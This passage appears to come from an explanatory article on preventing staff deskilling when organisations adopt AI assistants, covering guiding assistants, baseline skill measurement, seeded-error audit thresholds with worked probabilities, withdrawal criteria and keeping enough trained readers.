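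A designer can also change how the AI helps. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that metacognitive feedback, which makes people think about how they are using the assistant, led them to delegate less thinking to it. It also reports that assistants that guide people instead of giving answers can prevent a loss of performance, but have not yet made people better than those who practise without AI. Such an assistant may suit a trainee, but not an expert who uses AI to save time.

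Until there is better evidence, an organisation should measure its own staff's unaided performance before launch and at regular intervals afterwards. Without the first measurement, it won't know whether a later low score is a decline.

### When should an organisation withdraw the tool?

Susan Shelmerdine, a radiologist at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, advises hospitals to recognise when an AI tool no longer serves its purpose or another would do better, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Is it time for radiology to rethink its approach to AI?*. This is easier if the organisation sets limits before launch, when staff don't yet rely on the tool. It might pause the AI after a serious error reaches a patient, when accuracy on local cases falls below a set level, or when reviewers catch too few of the errors planted to test them.

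The pass mark for a seeded-error test has to allow for chance. Suppose reviewers normally catch 80% of seeded errors, and the organisation pauses the tool if they catch fewer than 20 of 30. Chance alone would trigger a needless pause after about 3% of audits. If the true catch rate fell to 60%, a single audit would trigger a pause about 71% of the time. Monthly audits would find the problem sooner, but would carry about a 27% chance of at least one needless pause a year. A sensible response to a low score would be to add a second reviewer for high-risk cases and repeat the test with more errors, then withdraw the tool if the second result is also poor.

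The organisation also needs enough people with the skills to take over from the AI. Lenharo describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated system that did not use AI for more than a decade. When they lost it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. In the MASAI trial, standard double reading took 79% more readings than AI-supported screening, so a programme that had cut its staff to match the lower workload would have too few readers if it switched the AI off.
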